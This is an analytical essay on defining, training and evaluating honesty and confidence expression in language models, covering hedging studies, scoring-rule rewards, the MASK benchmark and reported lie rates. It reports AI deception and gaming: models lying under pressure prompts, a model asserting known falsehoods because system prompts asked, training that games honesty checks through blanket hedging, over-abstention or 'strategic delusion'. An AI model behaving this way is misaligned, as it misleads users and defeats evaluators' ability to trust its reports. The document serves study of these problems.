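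In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Gani, Meskin and colleagues applied a similar score to models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They scored each step against three estimates of confidence, based on the model's internal representations, its token probabilities and repeated samples. On short texts, the model that judged decisiveness agreed closely with human ratings (a correlation of 0.88). The three confidence estimates agreed much less well with one another. On olympiad mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had an average decisiveness of 0.83 and an average confidence of 0.76, 0.91 or 0.73, depending on the method. So the model overstated its confidence on average by two of the estimates and understated it by the other.

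Their results also show that faithful calibration can differ greatly from accuracy. On a set of very hard expert questions, the model QwQ-32B gave the right final answer 11% of the time. The average decisiveness of its reasoning was 0.55, and all three estimates of its confidence were higher, at 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70. Its wording was far more confident than its accuracy justified, yet less confident than the model apparently was. Training a model to reason did not by itself make its wording more faithful, and the prompts that had helped other models mostly failed.

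Cut-offs can also create a misleading pattern. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with confidence estimated from behaviour on 831 items, and divided each at 0.5. This produced 90 cases of excessive hedging and only 9 of unwarranted certainty. The imbalance doesn't show that the models hedge too much, because in eight of the nine test settings the stated confidence never rose above 0.5 after calibration, so those settings could hardly produce a case of unwarranted certainty. Without the cut-off, the average difference between the two measures was −0.006, practically zero.

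### Whether a model's uncertainty words track its confidence

The decisiveness score is based on how people interpret a model's words. But a model might use hedges in its own way, such as saying "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.8, and an attentive user could in principle learn this habit. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models are consistent in how they use such phrases. They gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets and asked them to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence, estimated from repeated answers, over the sentences that contained it. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

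Within a single dataset, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with an error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied averages from one dataset to another, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. A user who had learned what a model's "perhaps" meant in answers to legal questions might therefore misread it in answers to science questions.

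The phrases also had similar averages. Liu and Cohan measured the spread of these averages within each dataset as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which ranged from 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.29 for the model with the widest spread. If Gemini's phrases averaged 0.8, the standard deviation would be only about 0.06, so "probably" and "perhaps" might reflect almost the same confidence. The larger models in each family were usually more consistent across datasets but distinguished less between phrases.

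The ranking of phrases by confidence seemed more stable, with a correlation between datasets of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. However, much of this stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. So a model's choice of hedge is probably much weaker evidence of its confidence than whether it hedges at all. The experiment covered mostly short answers, and models can express doubt in other ways in longer ones.

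Hedging is a poor guide to errors too. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones, and 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong. The probability that hedging would rank a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one was 0.56, where guessing would give 0.5. These figures compare the models' words with the facts, not with their credences, so some of the unhedged errors may have been sincere.

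Some of the questions lacked information needed to identify their subject. Of 471 attempted answers to these questions, only 27 stated an assumption or pointed out the gap first. Similarly, an assistant asked for the opening hours of "the museum" in a city with several might pick one and give its hours without qualification. It could be 0.97 confident in those hours but much less confident that the user meant that museum. Comparing its words only with its credence in the hours would miss this uncertainty.

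People respond to hedges. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to all of an AI worker's wrong turns and none of its correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct turns didn't change significantly. A more realistic version used the worker's own uncertainty to decide where to hedge. It sometimes hedged correct turns, which people then rated as less likely to be correct. When it failed to hedge an error, acceptance of the error rose from 56% to 62%. This might be because people who see a system hedge some claims assume the others are safer, so selective hedging could make a missing hedge more misleading.

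### Belief and commitment

Asad and colleagues separately measured belief and commitment, the two things that Marsili says words like "certainly" change. The models in their study used a ten-level scale to rate their belief in each answer and their commitment to defending it, and the researchers converted these ratings to numbers between 0 and 1. The gap between the two is commitment minus belief, a formula that closely resembles Jung's.

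The main experiments used Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash on three benchmarks: 100 ethical scenarios from ThoughtCrime, 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench and 334 items from MASK. Another model judged whether each answer was deceptive, given the question and the reasoning. Its judgements agreed well with human annotators'.

Some answers on DeceptionBench and MASK were deceptive even though nobody had asked for a false answer. For these, Qwen and GLM reported more commitment than belief in all eight comparisons, with average gaps of 0.03 to 0.31. For the other answers, average reported commitment was lower than average reported belief by 0.001 to 0.17. GPT-OSS gave too few deceptive answers for a precise comparison. When Qwen and GLM rated the same answers in a fresh conversation, their belief in the deceptive ones remained low, averaging 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for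 the rest.

In all four comparisons, low belief alone was a better sign of deception than the gap. For Qwen, the chance that a deceptive answer had a lower reported belief than another answer was 0.88 on DeceptionBench and 0.86 on MASK, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for commitment. This suggests that an evaluator should look at belief as well as the gap, but it doesn't refute Jung's definition, because deception is broader than lying.

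Commitment seems to matter more to readers, who can't see the model's belief. They favoured the deceptive answer with higher commitment in 78% of pairs, and answers with higher commitment sounded more confident to them. Asad and colleagues don't claim that commitment caused the preference, because the answers differed in other ways.

Both measures are self-reports. A model that rates its belief at 0.1 may not have that credence, and one that reports it could firmly defend an answer might abandon it as soon as a user objects. Reported belief can also fail to flag false answers. Asad and colleagues tested two altered models that reported average beliefs of 0.84 and 0.87 in answers that were false. Either these models believed the answers and were mistaken rather than lying, or their reports were as unreliable as their answers.

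## Writing the definition into training

Developers usually teach a model how to answer through reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, a program or another model scores each answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that scoring, the museum assistant does better on average by saying "Yes, it is open" at a credence of 0.55 than by admitting that it doesn't know. To discourage such guesses, a developer has to change the scoring, and each account of dishonesty suggests a different change.

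### Penalties for wrong answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that ordinary scoring teaches models to bluff, because "I don't know" never scores better than a guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine score answers as right or wrong, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting ignorance. The paper proposes stating a confidence cut-off t in the instructions and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for a wrong answer.

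A system with credence c in its answer then expects to score

c − (1 − c) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above 0 when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t, so answering is better than abstaining only when confidence c is above the cut-off t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.

| Credence | Expected score at t = 0.5 | At t = 0.75 | At t = 0.95 |
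|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

The penalty trains a system towards Marsili's comparative condition when t is 0.5, and towards Carson's weaker condition when t is 0.95, if believing something means giving it a probability of at least 0.95. At t = 0.5, the penalty also has the same result for best guesses as Marsili's condition. An assistant that gives five o'clock a probability of 0.4, and every other closing time less, should abstain.

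A definition of lying forbids some assertions but doesn't require any, whereas the reward favors answering whenever confidence is above t. An assistant that stays silent at 0.8 when t is 0.75 gives up 0.2 points. The reward also has no category for hedged answers such as "It's probably open". Kalai and colleagues admit that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) adds that such penalties ignore how a model spreads its remaining probability. Suppose two assistants both answer "five o'clock" with a probability of 0.4. The first assigns the remaining 0.6 to wrong times, and the second assigns it to "I don't know". They get the same score, though the first is much more likely to mislead someone if asked again. The paper proposes grading the whole distribution instead.

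Telling a model the cut-off doesn't work well, at least for small models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a cut-off of t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. The models were apparently responding to the suggested phrase rather than to the cut-off.

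The models may have failed because they didn't know their own confidence, so Moon ran a second test that supplied it. The prompt gave a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a measure where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the cut-off scores 0, so they barely used the probability they were given.

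Larger models respond more sensibly. Moon reports that four frontier models in a case study by Kalai and co-authors abstained more as the threshold t rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored higher by abstaining every time. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma gave too little weight to its confidence: a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. Without any instruction, it abstained only when its confidence fell below about 39%. If that confidence is a credence, Gemma routinely asserts claims to which it assigns a probability below 50%, though many of them may be best guesses among several options.

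Moon also trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, on decisions that followed the rule. After training on two cut-offs, the model didn't apply others consistently, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A version trained on four cut-offs answered less often as t rose, but it still failed the test Moon had fixed in advance, mainly because its decisions didn't match the rule.

A developer could instead apply the cut-off outside the model, with a program that shows an answer only if a corrected P(True) reading exceeds t. The system then cannot answer more often as t rises. The program worked clearly better than the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5 when Moon had corrected the reading on the same questions. When the correction came from a different dataset, the program did worse than the line at t = 0.75.

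### Scoring the stated confidence

On the expected-accuracy account, what matters is how far an answer leaves the listener from the truth. If the assistant gives a number and the user adopts it, a developer can measure this by applying a scoring rule to the number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q, with the reward

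y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The best number to state is therefore p, which earns p² on average, and the best answer is the one most likely to be right. If p is 0.55 for "open", then "open, 55%" earns an average of 0.30, while "open, 90%" earns 0.18 and "closed, 45%" earns 0.20.

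Both terms are necessary. Under the Brier score alone, an assistant could get a perfect score by saying that the museum closes at 3 a.m. and stating 0% confidence. The full reward for that answer is 0, while "five o'clock, 40%" earns 0.16 on average if it is right 40% of the time.

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score brings the problem back. "Five o'clock, 40%" would then earn −0.27, while the absurd answer would earn 0. Any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would also earn less than the absurd one. Damani and colleagues prove their result for scoring rules with bounded penalties, provided the reward for correctness has enough weight. The proof doesn't cover the logarithmic score because its penalties are unbounded.

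Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
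| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration term lowered accuracy by about one point. When the model trained only on correctness was asked to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. The gain only partly carried over to new subjects, where the error was still large, at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

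This reward is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers. Multiplying those scores by 1 − t doesn't change which choice is best, and makes a right answer worth 1 − t and a wrong one −t. If the developer draws t at random between 0 and 1, and the assistant answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t, then a right answer scores q − q²/2 and a wrong one −q²/2, averaged over all values of t. Doubling these gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used, which at a stated confidence of 0.8 is 0.96 for a right answer and −0.64 for a wrong one. Moon cites the general result that proper scoring rules are mixtures of cut-off scores. A developer who can't justify any particular cut-off can therefore average over all of them, provided the system states its confidence as a number.

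### Scoring what a reader comes to believe

Most answers contain words rather than percentages, and users may not take a percentage at face value. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes a reward that works with ordinary prose. The model writes a long answer, a reader uses it to forecast the answer to a related question, and the model's reward depends on how good the forecast is. Human readers would be slow, so a small neural network replaces them during training. It extracts possible answers from the text and gives each a probability.

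This is probably the most direct way to train for the expected-accuracy account. Suppose readers move to a credence of 0.9 after reading "Yes, it is open", 0.75 after "It's probably open" and 0.5 after "It might be open". The table shows how much worse the assistant should expect readers' Brier score to be than if they shared its credence.

| Credence | "Yes, it is open" | "It's probably open" | "It might be open" |
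|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.123 | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.090 |
| 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.221 |

The best wording gets firmer as the credence rises, and the change from "probably" to a bare assertion comes at 0.825, the midpoint between the two readings. The reward also partly solves the problem of the helpful denial, because it compares an assertion with every other answer the model might give, while Krauss's requirement compares it only with saying nothing. In the earlier case, the user's credence was 0.1 and the assistant's was 0.4. "Yes, it is open" moved the user to 0.6, but "There's a fair chance it's open" could move them to 0.4, which scores better.

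The method depends on readers' responses, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that people differ substantially in how much confidence they hear in a hedge. That study used the average reading in training but called this suboptimal and suggested using the whole spread of readings. This choice can change which answer is best. Suppose half of readers take "probably" to mean 0.6 and half take it to mean 0.9. The average is still 0.75, but for an assistant at 0.8, the expected loss is 0.003 when calculated from the average reading and 0.025 when calculated from individual readings. If everyone reads "Yes, it is open" as 0.9, its loss is only 0.010, so the bare assertion would now score better under a reward based on individual readers.

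### A bar that moves with the stakes

If the norm of assertion depends on the listener's situation, the penalty for a wrong answer should too. Putting the required credence of L ÷ (G + L) into the penalty formula gives L ÷ G, the user's loss from acting on a false claim divided by their gain from acting on a true one. For the three museum visitors described earlier, the penalty should therefore be 0.2 points when answering the neighbour, 3 for the day tripper and 19 for the person who would fly in.

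The developer would also need a minimum cut-off of 0.5, because the neighbour's cut-off is only 0.17. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty might reflect real harms, but they consider this impractical because the harms depend on the question, the application and the users. This is partly why they prefer to state a somewhat arbitrary cut-off in the instructions.

A developer cannot teach the knowledge rule just by penalizing wrong answers, however large the penalty. Even at t = 0.99, where a mistake loses 99 points, Lucy's claim about the lottery ticket has an expected score of 0.95, although on the usual view the rule forbids it. To train for knowledge, the developer would have to score the source of the answer as well, perhaps by giving points for "Yes, it is open" only if the assistant had looked up the museum's notice. This is feasible when the developer has a record of the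 assistant's searches, but much harder when the assistant answers from memory.

### Matching words to credence

Someone who defines dishonesty as a mismatch between a model's wording and its credence would reward the model when the two agree. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does something similar through fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. The method samples an answer from the model and estimates the model's confidence in it from further samples. It then adds a hedge assigned to that level of confidence and trains the model on the result. Sampling follows the model's own probabilities, with no extra weight on the most likely words. The method aims to change how the model hedges without changing what it claims.

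Because this process doesn't check answers against the truth, an assistant that says "closed" in 19 of 20 samples learns to say "closed" firmly even if the museum is open. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and think developers can reduce them only by giving models more knowledge.

### Scored against the facts or against the credence

The penalties, the scoring rules and the reader's forecast all compare what the assistant says with the facts. They train accuracy and calibration, but honesty requires comparing what the assistant says with what it believes. The earlier example of three assistants, each right about six museums in ten, shows that the two comparisons can conflict. The fourth column gives the average reward under the formula of Damani and colleagues. The last column gives a simple reward for honesty, −(stated confidence − credence)².

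| Assistant | Credence | Stated confidence | Scored against the facts | Scored against credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 90% | 0.27 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 60% | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| C | 0.6 | 60% | 0.36 | 0 |

Scoring A's answers against the facts will push it to say "60%". A might become less confident, like C, or it might keep its credence of 0.9 and learn to state a smaller number, like B. Both would earn the same reward. Miao and Ungar's steering of stated confidence suggests that an outcome like B is possible. The fall in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 shows that the model's stated numbers came to match how often it was right, but not that they came to match its credence.

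Proper scoring rules are supposed to make forecasters report their actual credences. They do so when forecasters work out their expected score from their own credence and choose the number that maximises it. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model according to the scores it actually receives. Over thousands of questions, the number that scores best is the real rate of success, and p in the theorem of Damani and colleagues is that rate, not the model's estimate of it.

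The conflict is worse when the answer key is wrong. Suppose a developer bases the key on an old guidebook that lists the museum as open on Mondays. The assistant has read a newer notice and is 95% confident that the museum is closed on Mondays. Training penalizes it for saying so and rewards it for saying "Yes, it is open", which is a plain lie under every account of dishonesty that considers credence.

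Scoring against credence isn't enough by itself either, because a system that was certain of everything and always said so would get the maximum score, however often it was wrong. Adding this reward to the one for scoring against the facts makes C the best of the three, but it can also reward answers that are neither honest nor calibrated, since beliefs may change more slowly than words. If A's credence stays at 0.9 while it is right 60% of the time, it maximises the sum by saying 75%. It seems better to train in stages, first improving the model's beliefs by scoring against the facts, then measuring its credence and training its wording to match.

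### Hedging, silence and gaming

Each of these rewards can produce a system that scores well without being more honest. One such system hedges on everything. Suppose half the museums in a set are each open with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.3. An assistant that says "60%" about all of them has no calibration error, but its average Brier score is 0.24, worse than the 0.15 of an assistant that gives the right probability for each group. Rewarding low calibration error will therefore not discourage this hedging, but rewarding a low Brier score will partly correct it.

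Stated confidence that hardly differs between right and wrong answers is the warning sign. The model that Damani and colleagues trained had some of this weakness. Its calibration error was only 0.03, but a right answer had only a 69% chance of getting higher confidence than a wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give 50%.

Penalties, in turn, can teach a system to abstain too much. At t = 0.75, all 12 of Moon's model versions scored between −1.08 and −0.23 per question, so each would have done better by never answering. When they had to answer, they were right on only 35% to 61% of questions. Such a system can improve much more easily by learning to say "I don't know" every time than by learning which questions it can answer. Moon cites a 2026 study by Che and co-authors in which reinforcement learning with an option to abstain could collapse into always abstaining.

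Even a model that abstains carefully will withhold many right answers if its confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had a 71% chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one. Reducing its errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. When the chance of ranking them correctly was 85%, near the top of the range they found in published studies, the loss was still about 28%.

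An evaluator can detect excess abstention by making the system answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets right. Excess abstention is a problem for honesty as well as usefulness, because "I don't know" is a claim about what the system believes. An assistant that says it when its credence in an answer is 0.97, because training made abstaining safer than answering, misrepresents its confidence much as it would by overstating it.

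A third failure is that training can change the measured credence instead of the wording. Suppose the assistant says "open" in 11 of 20 samples, always as plain fact, and readers take the plain sentence to express a confidence of 0.95. The gap between wording and measured credence is 0.40. The assistant could close the gap by hedging, but it could also learn to say "open" in all 20 samples. That would raise its measured credence to 1 and cut the gap to 0.05, though the assistant would have learned nothing about the museum. The fine-tuning method partly avoids this because it fixes the samples before choosing the hedges.

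Other measures have similar weaknesses. A system rewarded for satisfying a probe could learn to change the activations the probe reads, and one rewarded for a simulated reader's forecasts could learn phrases that affect the simulation but not people. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* guards against this by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Gaming usually shows up as a growing gap between the measure used in training and one that wasn't, so a developer should keep at least one measure of credence, and some human readers, out of training.

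### Believing what it pays to say

The system could also come to believe whatever it is rewarded for saying. Suppose a travel company trains the assistant to get bookings, and penalises it when its words don't match its measured credence. The assistant's credence that a museum is open is 0.3. Saying "Yes, it is open" gets the booking but fails the honesty check, while saying "It's probably closed" passes the check but loses the booking. If its credence rose to 0.9, it could say "Yes, it is open", get the booking and pass the check. The assistant doesn't need to plan this, since training favours any change that raises the score.

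Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion", and it is one of their main reasons for preferring standards of truthfulness. Someone who checks the museum's hours will find that the answer was false, whatever the assistant believed. People may deceive themselves in a milder way, if Leblois and Bonnefon are right that doubt makes it easier for people to tell themselves they aren't really lying.

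A developer could look for this drift by comparing claims that bring in money with similar claims that don't. Suppose neutral conversations before training showed that the assistant's credence in similar claims about two groups of museums was 0.6. If after training its credence is 0.85 for the museums that pay a commission and still 0.6 for the others, and no new information explains the difference, the reward has probably distorted its beliefs.

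Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' wider definition treats deliberate self-delusion as a dishonest plan, but gradual drift during training may not involve a plan.

Another reply is that false beliefs would hurt the assistant's performance on other tasks. If it also plans routes and loses points when users arrive at closed museums, a false belief about opening hours will lower its score. This penalty should help keep beliefs accurate if the assistant uses them for many purposes, but it won't protect beliefs that nobody ever corrects. The reply also assumes that the same internal state guides both the sales talk and the route planning, which developers can't take for granted.

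A more practical reply is to compare the assistant's words with the credence of a copy saved before the commercial training began. The copy still gives a probability of 0.3 that the museum is open, so "Yes, it is open" fails the check even if the assistant has come to believe it. However, the check also penalises real learning. If the museum starts opening on Mondays and the assistant finds out, its honest answer will disagree with the copy. The developer would need to update the copy regularly, using training that rewards only accuracy.

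Truthfulness standards have problems too. Evans and colleagues warn that whoever decides what counts as true will make mistakes, and that political interests could capture the process and use it for censorship or propaganda, so they would limit enforcement to egregious falsehoods. Many claims, such as forecasts and disputed explanations, also can't be checked yet. For those claims, the only available test is whether the system says what it believes, and drift would be hardest to notice.

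The argument is convincing against rewarding honesty and profit without ever checking the facts. It is a weaker argument for dropping honesty as a target, because a reward for truth alone doesn't distinguish B from C. It is more natural to conclude that training should target both truth and honesty, with checks on factual claims to keep the system's beliefs accurate and a separate comparison to keep its statements consistent with those beliefs.

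### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells the assistant not to mislead people, either by making "intentionally untrue statements" or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding (OpenAI, 2025, October version). The first part is close to the standard definition of lying, and the second covers misleading silence, which no definition based on assertion can cover. Neither part mentions credences, but one of the examples implies a strict standard. A user who has cheated on his partner asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the assistant replies, "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry." OpenAI classes this as a white lie and forbids it. The assistant may well think forgiveness is more likely than not, in which case the comparative condition would allow the reply, even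 though the assistant lacks the certainty it expresses.

A separate guideline on uncertainty is closest to a norm of assertion that requires more confidence when the stakes are higher. Its rule of thumb is that the assistant should express uncertainty whenever this would or should affect what the user does, with more caution when a mistake could cause serious harm. At a credence of 0.8, the museum assistant could therefore give the neighbour a plain "yes" but should warn the person about to book a flight that it might be wrong. Under the guideline, ordinary phrases such as "I think" and "It might be" are preferable to percentages, unless someone asks for a number. These phrases sound natural, but a developer can't apply a scoring rule to them without first estimating how readers interpret them.

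OpenAI's guideline also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This ranking depends on whether the answer is right, not on the assistant's credence, so a reward built on it would train calibration rather than honesty. The ranking also doesn't determine when to hedge. Suppose a developer gives the five outcomes 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. At a credence of c, a plain answer has an expected score of 4c − 2 and a hedged one 2c − 1. The plain answer's score is always twice the hedged one's, so the assistant should answer plainly above 0.5, stay silent below it, and never hedge. If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of 2, the ranking is unchanged, but the plain answer's expected score becomes 6c − 4. Hedging is then best between 0.5 and 0.75, so the assistant would say "I think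 it's open" at 0.55 and "Yes, it is open" at 0.8.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update to the Model Spec on August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

The October 2025 version allows explicit instructions to override the rule against lying. In one example, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to say it doesn't know, or to deflect, if users ask about the underlying model. A user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, and the approved answer begins, "I'm not sure". The developer's instructions state that it does, so Fred presumably has a credence close to 1 and expresses doubt anyway. Comparing the answer's wording with Fred's credence would show a large mismatch, which a test for overstated confidence alone would miss.

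## Writing the definition into evaluations

An honesty evaluation uses a scoring rule to turn transcripts into a figure, such as "this model lied in 27% of cases". That rule contains a definition of dishonesty, even if its designers never discuss one. MASK, a benchmark whose results several developers now report when they release a model, shows how much the definition affects the figure.

### How MASK decides that a model lied

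The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) from 1,500 examples. They published 1,000 and kept 500 private to detect whether models had been fitted to the public ones. Each example has a proposition with one value left open (such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%), the correct value, and a human-written "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false. Some prompts ask for disinformation or invented statistics, and others ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

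Scale Labs' *MASK*, the page for the benchmark's public ranking, gives the clearest account of the procedure. Applied to an assistant that a tour company has told to sell Monday museum tickets, it would go like this:

1. In a neutral conversation, the evaluator asks three separate times whether the museum is open on Monday. If the answers differ, the assistant has no belief.
2. If they agree, the evaluator asks two related questions, such as whether someone could see the galleries on a Monday afternoon. An answer that conflicts with the first three also means no belief.
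3. The evaluator gives the assistant the company's instructions and a customer's question, and records the reply.
4. A judge model reduces the reply and the neutral answers to "open", "closed" or neither.
5. A program compares the results. If the reply and the belief differ, the reply is a lie, and if they match, it is honest. If the reply is evasive or there is no belief, it is neither.

One type of example, which makes up 27% of the private set, includes the relevant facts in the prompt. For these examples, the evaluator skips the first two steps and assumes that the model believes those facts.

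*The MASK Benchmark* defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. The procedure tests only whether the statement differs from the belief. The designers tried to write scenarios in which a false reply would plausibly deceive someone, but they did not check each reply for intent. They also left out lies of omission. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, after its replies, whether it had just lied, and its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive replies.

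### What happens to the uncertain middle

The procedure never records a credence. Suppose the museum assistant's neutral answers are "open" with probability equal to its credence c, so that at c = 0.55 it says "open" 55% of the time. If the three answers are independent, they all agree with probability c³ + (1 − c)³.

| Credence in "open" | Believes "open" | Believes "closed" | No belief |
|---|---|---|---|
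| 0.1 | 0% | 73% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 22% | 72% |
| 0.55 | 17% | 9% | 74% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 1% | 48% |
| 0.97 | 91% | 0% | 9% |

Nearly three-quarters of the cases at 0.4 and 0.55 drop out, and the two related questions would remove more. If the assistant says "Yes, it is open" under pressure when its credence in that answer is 0.4, it is lying under Marsili's comparative condition, but MASK would record a lie only about one time in five.

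An assistant might instead always give whichever answer it thinks more likely. It would then pass the consistency check at any credence, so MASK would in effect apply a cut-off of 0.5 and treat credences of 0.55 and 0.97 as the same belief. Whichever way the assistant chooses its answers, MASK counts the model as believing the claim, believing its opposite or believing neither, and so assumes a yes-or-no account of belief.

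The main score, 1 − P(lie), covers all examples, including those where the model has no belief. Scale Labs acknowledges that this raises the honesty score of models whose beliefs are unclear. It reports that evasive replies and missing beliefs together make up about 25–35% of responses. The share can be much larger for small models. The first three columns below follow from the paper's full results, and the last excludes responses that were neither honest nor lies.

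| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies as a share of honest replies and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest lie rate of the models tested, half that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But when it had a belief about something and committed to a claim about it, it lied more often than Claude did. It was right about only 23% of the propositions, so its low lie rate is probably due more to ignorance than to honesty.

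In a comment on the forum post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed a measure like the one in the last column. One of the designers replied that comparing models after dropping different examples for each might be unfair, and that some of the "evasive" replies are lies of omission, which still manipulate the listener. Both points seem right, and they are reasons to publish all the columns.

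The choice of measure also affects the paper's best-known finding. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty, which suggests that larger models lie more. The correlation with honesty weakened when the designers excluded examples on which a model had no belief, and also when they used a stricter test that counted a lie if any of ten runs contained one. It disappeared when they made both changes. They concluded that honesty does not improve with scale, but said they weren't confident that it gets worse.

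### Scores since 2025

In the original tests, lie rates for leading models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Recent scores are often much better. Scale Labs lists a top honesty score of 96.3% on the private examples, and 95.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 in "thinking" mode. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But progress has been uneven. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for the open model gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for the other models it compares.

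Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model had a lower honesty rate than any other Claude model released since Mythos Preview. The rate was lower because the model was more willing to follow system prompts that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, the model recognised that the claim was false but complied, partly because it judged the result "low-harm".

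Some of these replies may not be lies. When a user asks for a conspiracy theorist's monologue and the model writes one, the model isn't asserting the monologue's claims to the user. It is asserting them if a company's system prompt makes it tell unsuspecting customers the same thing. The model's credence in the claims is equally low in both cases, so a credence cut-off can't distinguish them, and the evaluator has to decide what counts as an assertion.

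xAI changed its grading for this reason. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the dishonesty rate on a modified version of MASK is 43% for Grok 4 and 27% for Grok 4.20. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* uses "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. The rate there is 0.67%, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 1.90% for the next model. The fall from 27% to 0.67% may reflect a more honest model, a more lenient definition or both. Scoring one model both ways would show how much the definition contributed.

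### What other benchmarks count

A small change to the belief check can also affect which answers count as lies. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reuses 300 MASK items but takes the majority of three neutral answers as the model's belief, where MASK requires all three to agree. If an assistant has a credence of 0.55 in "open" and its neutral answers follow that credence, the majority will be "closed" 43% of the time. If the assistant then says "open", the evaluator will record a lie even though the assistant thought "open" was more likely. MASK's stricter check reduces that risk to 9% but discards most such items.

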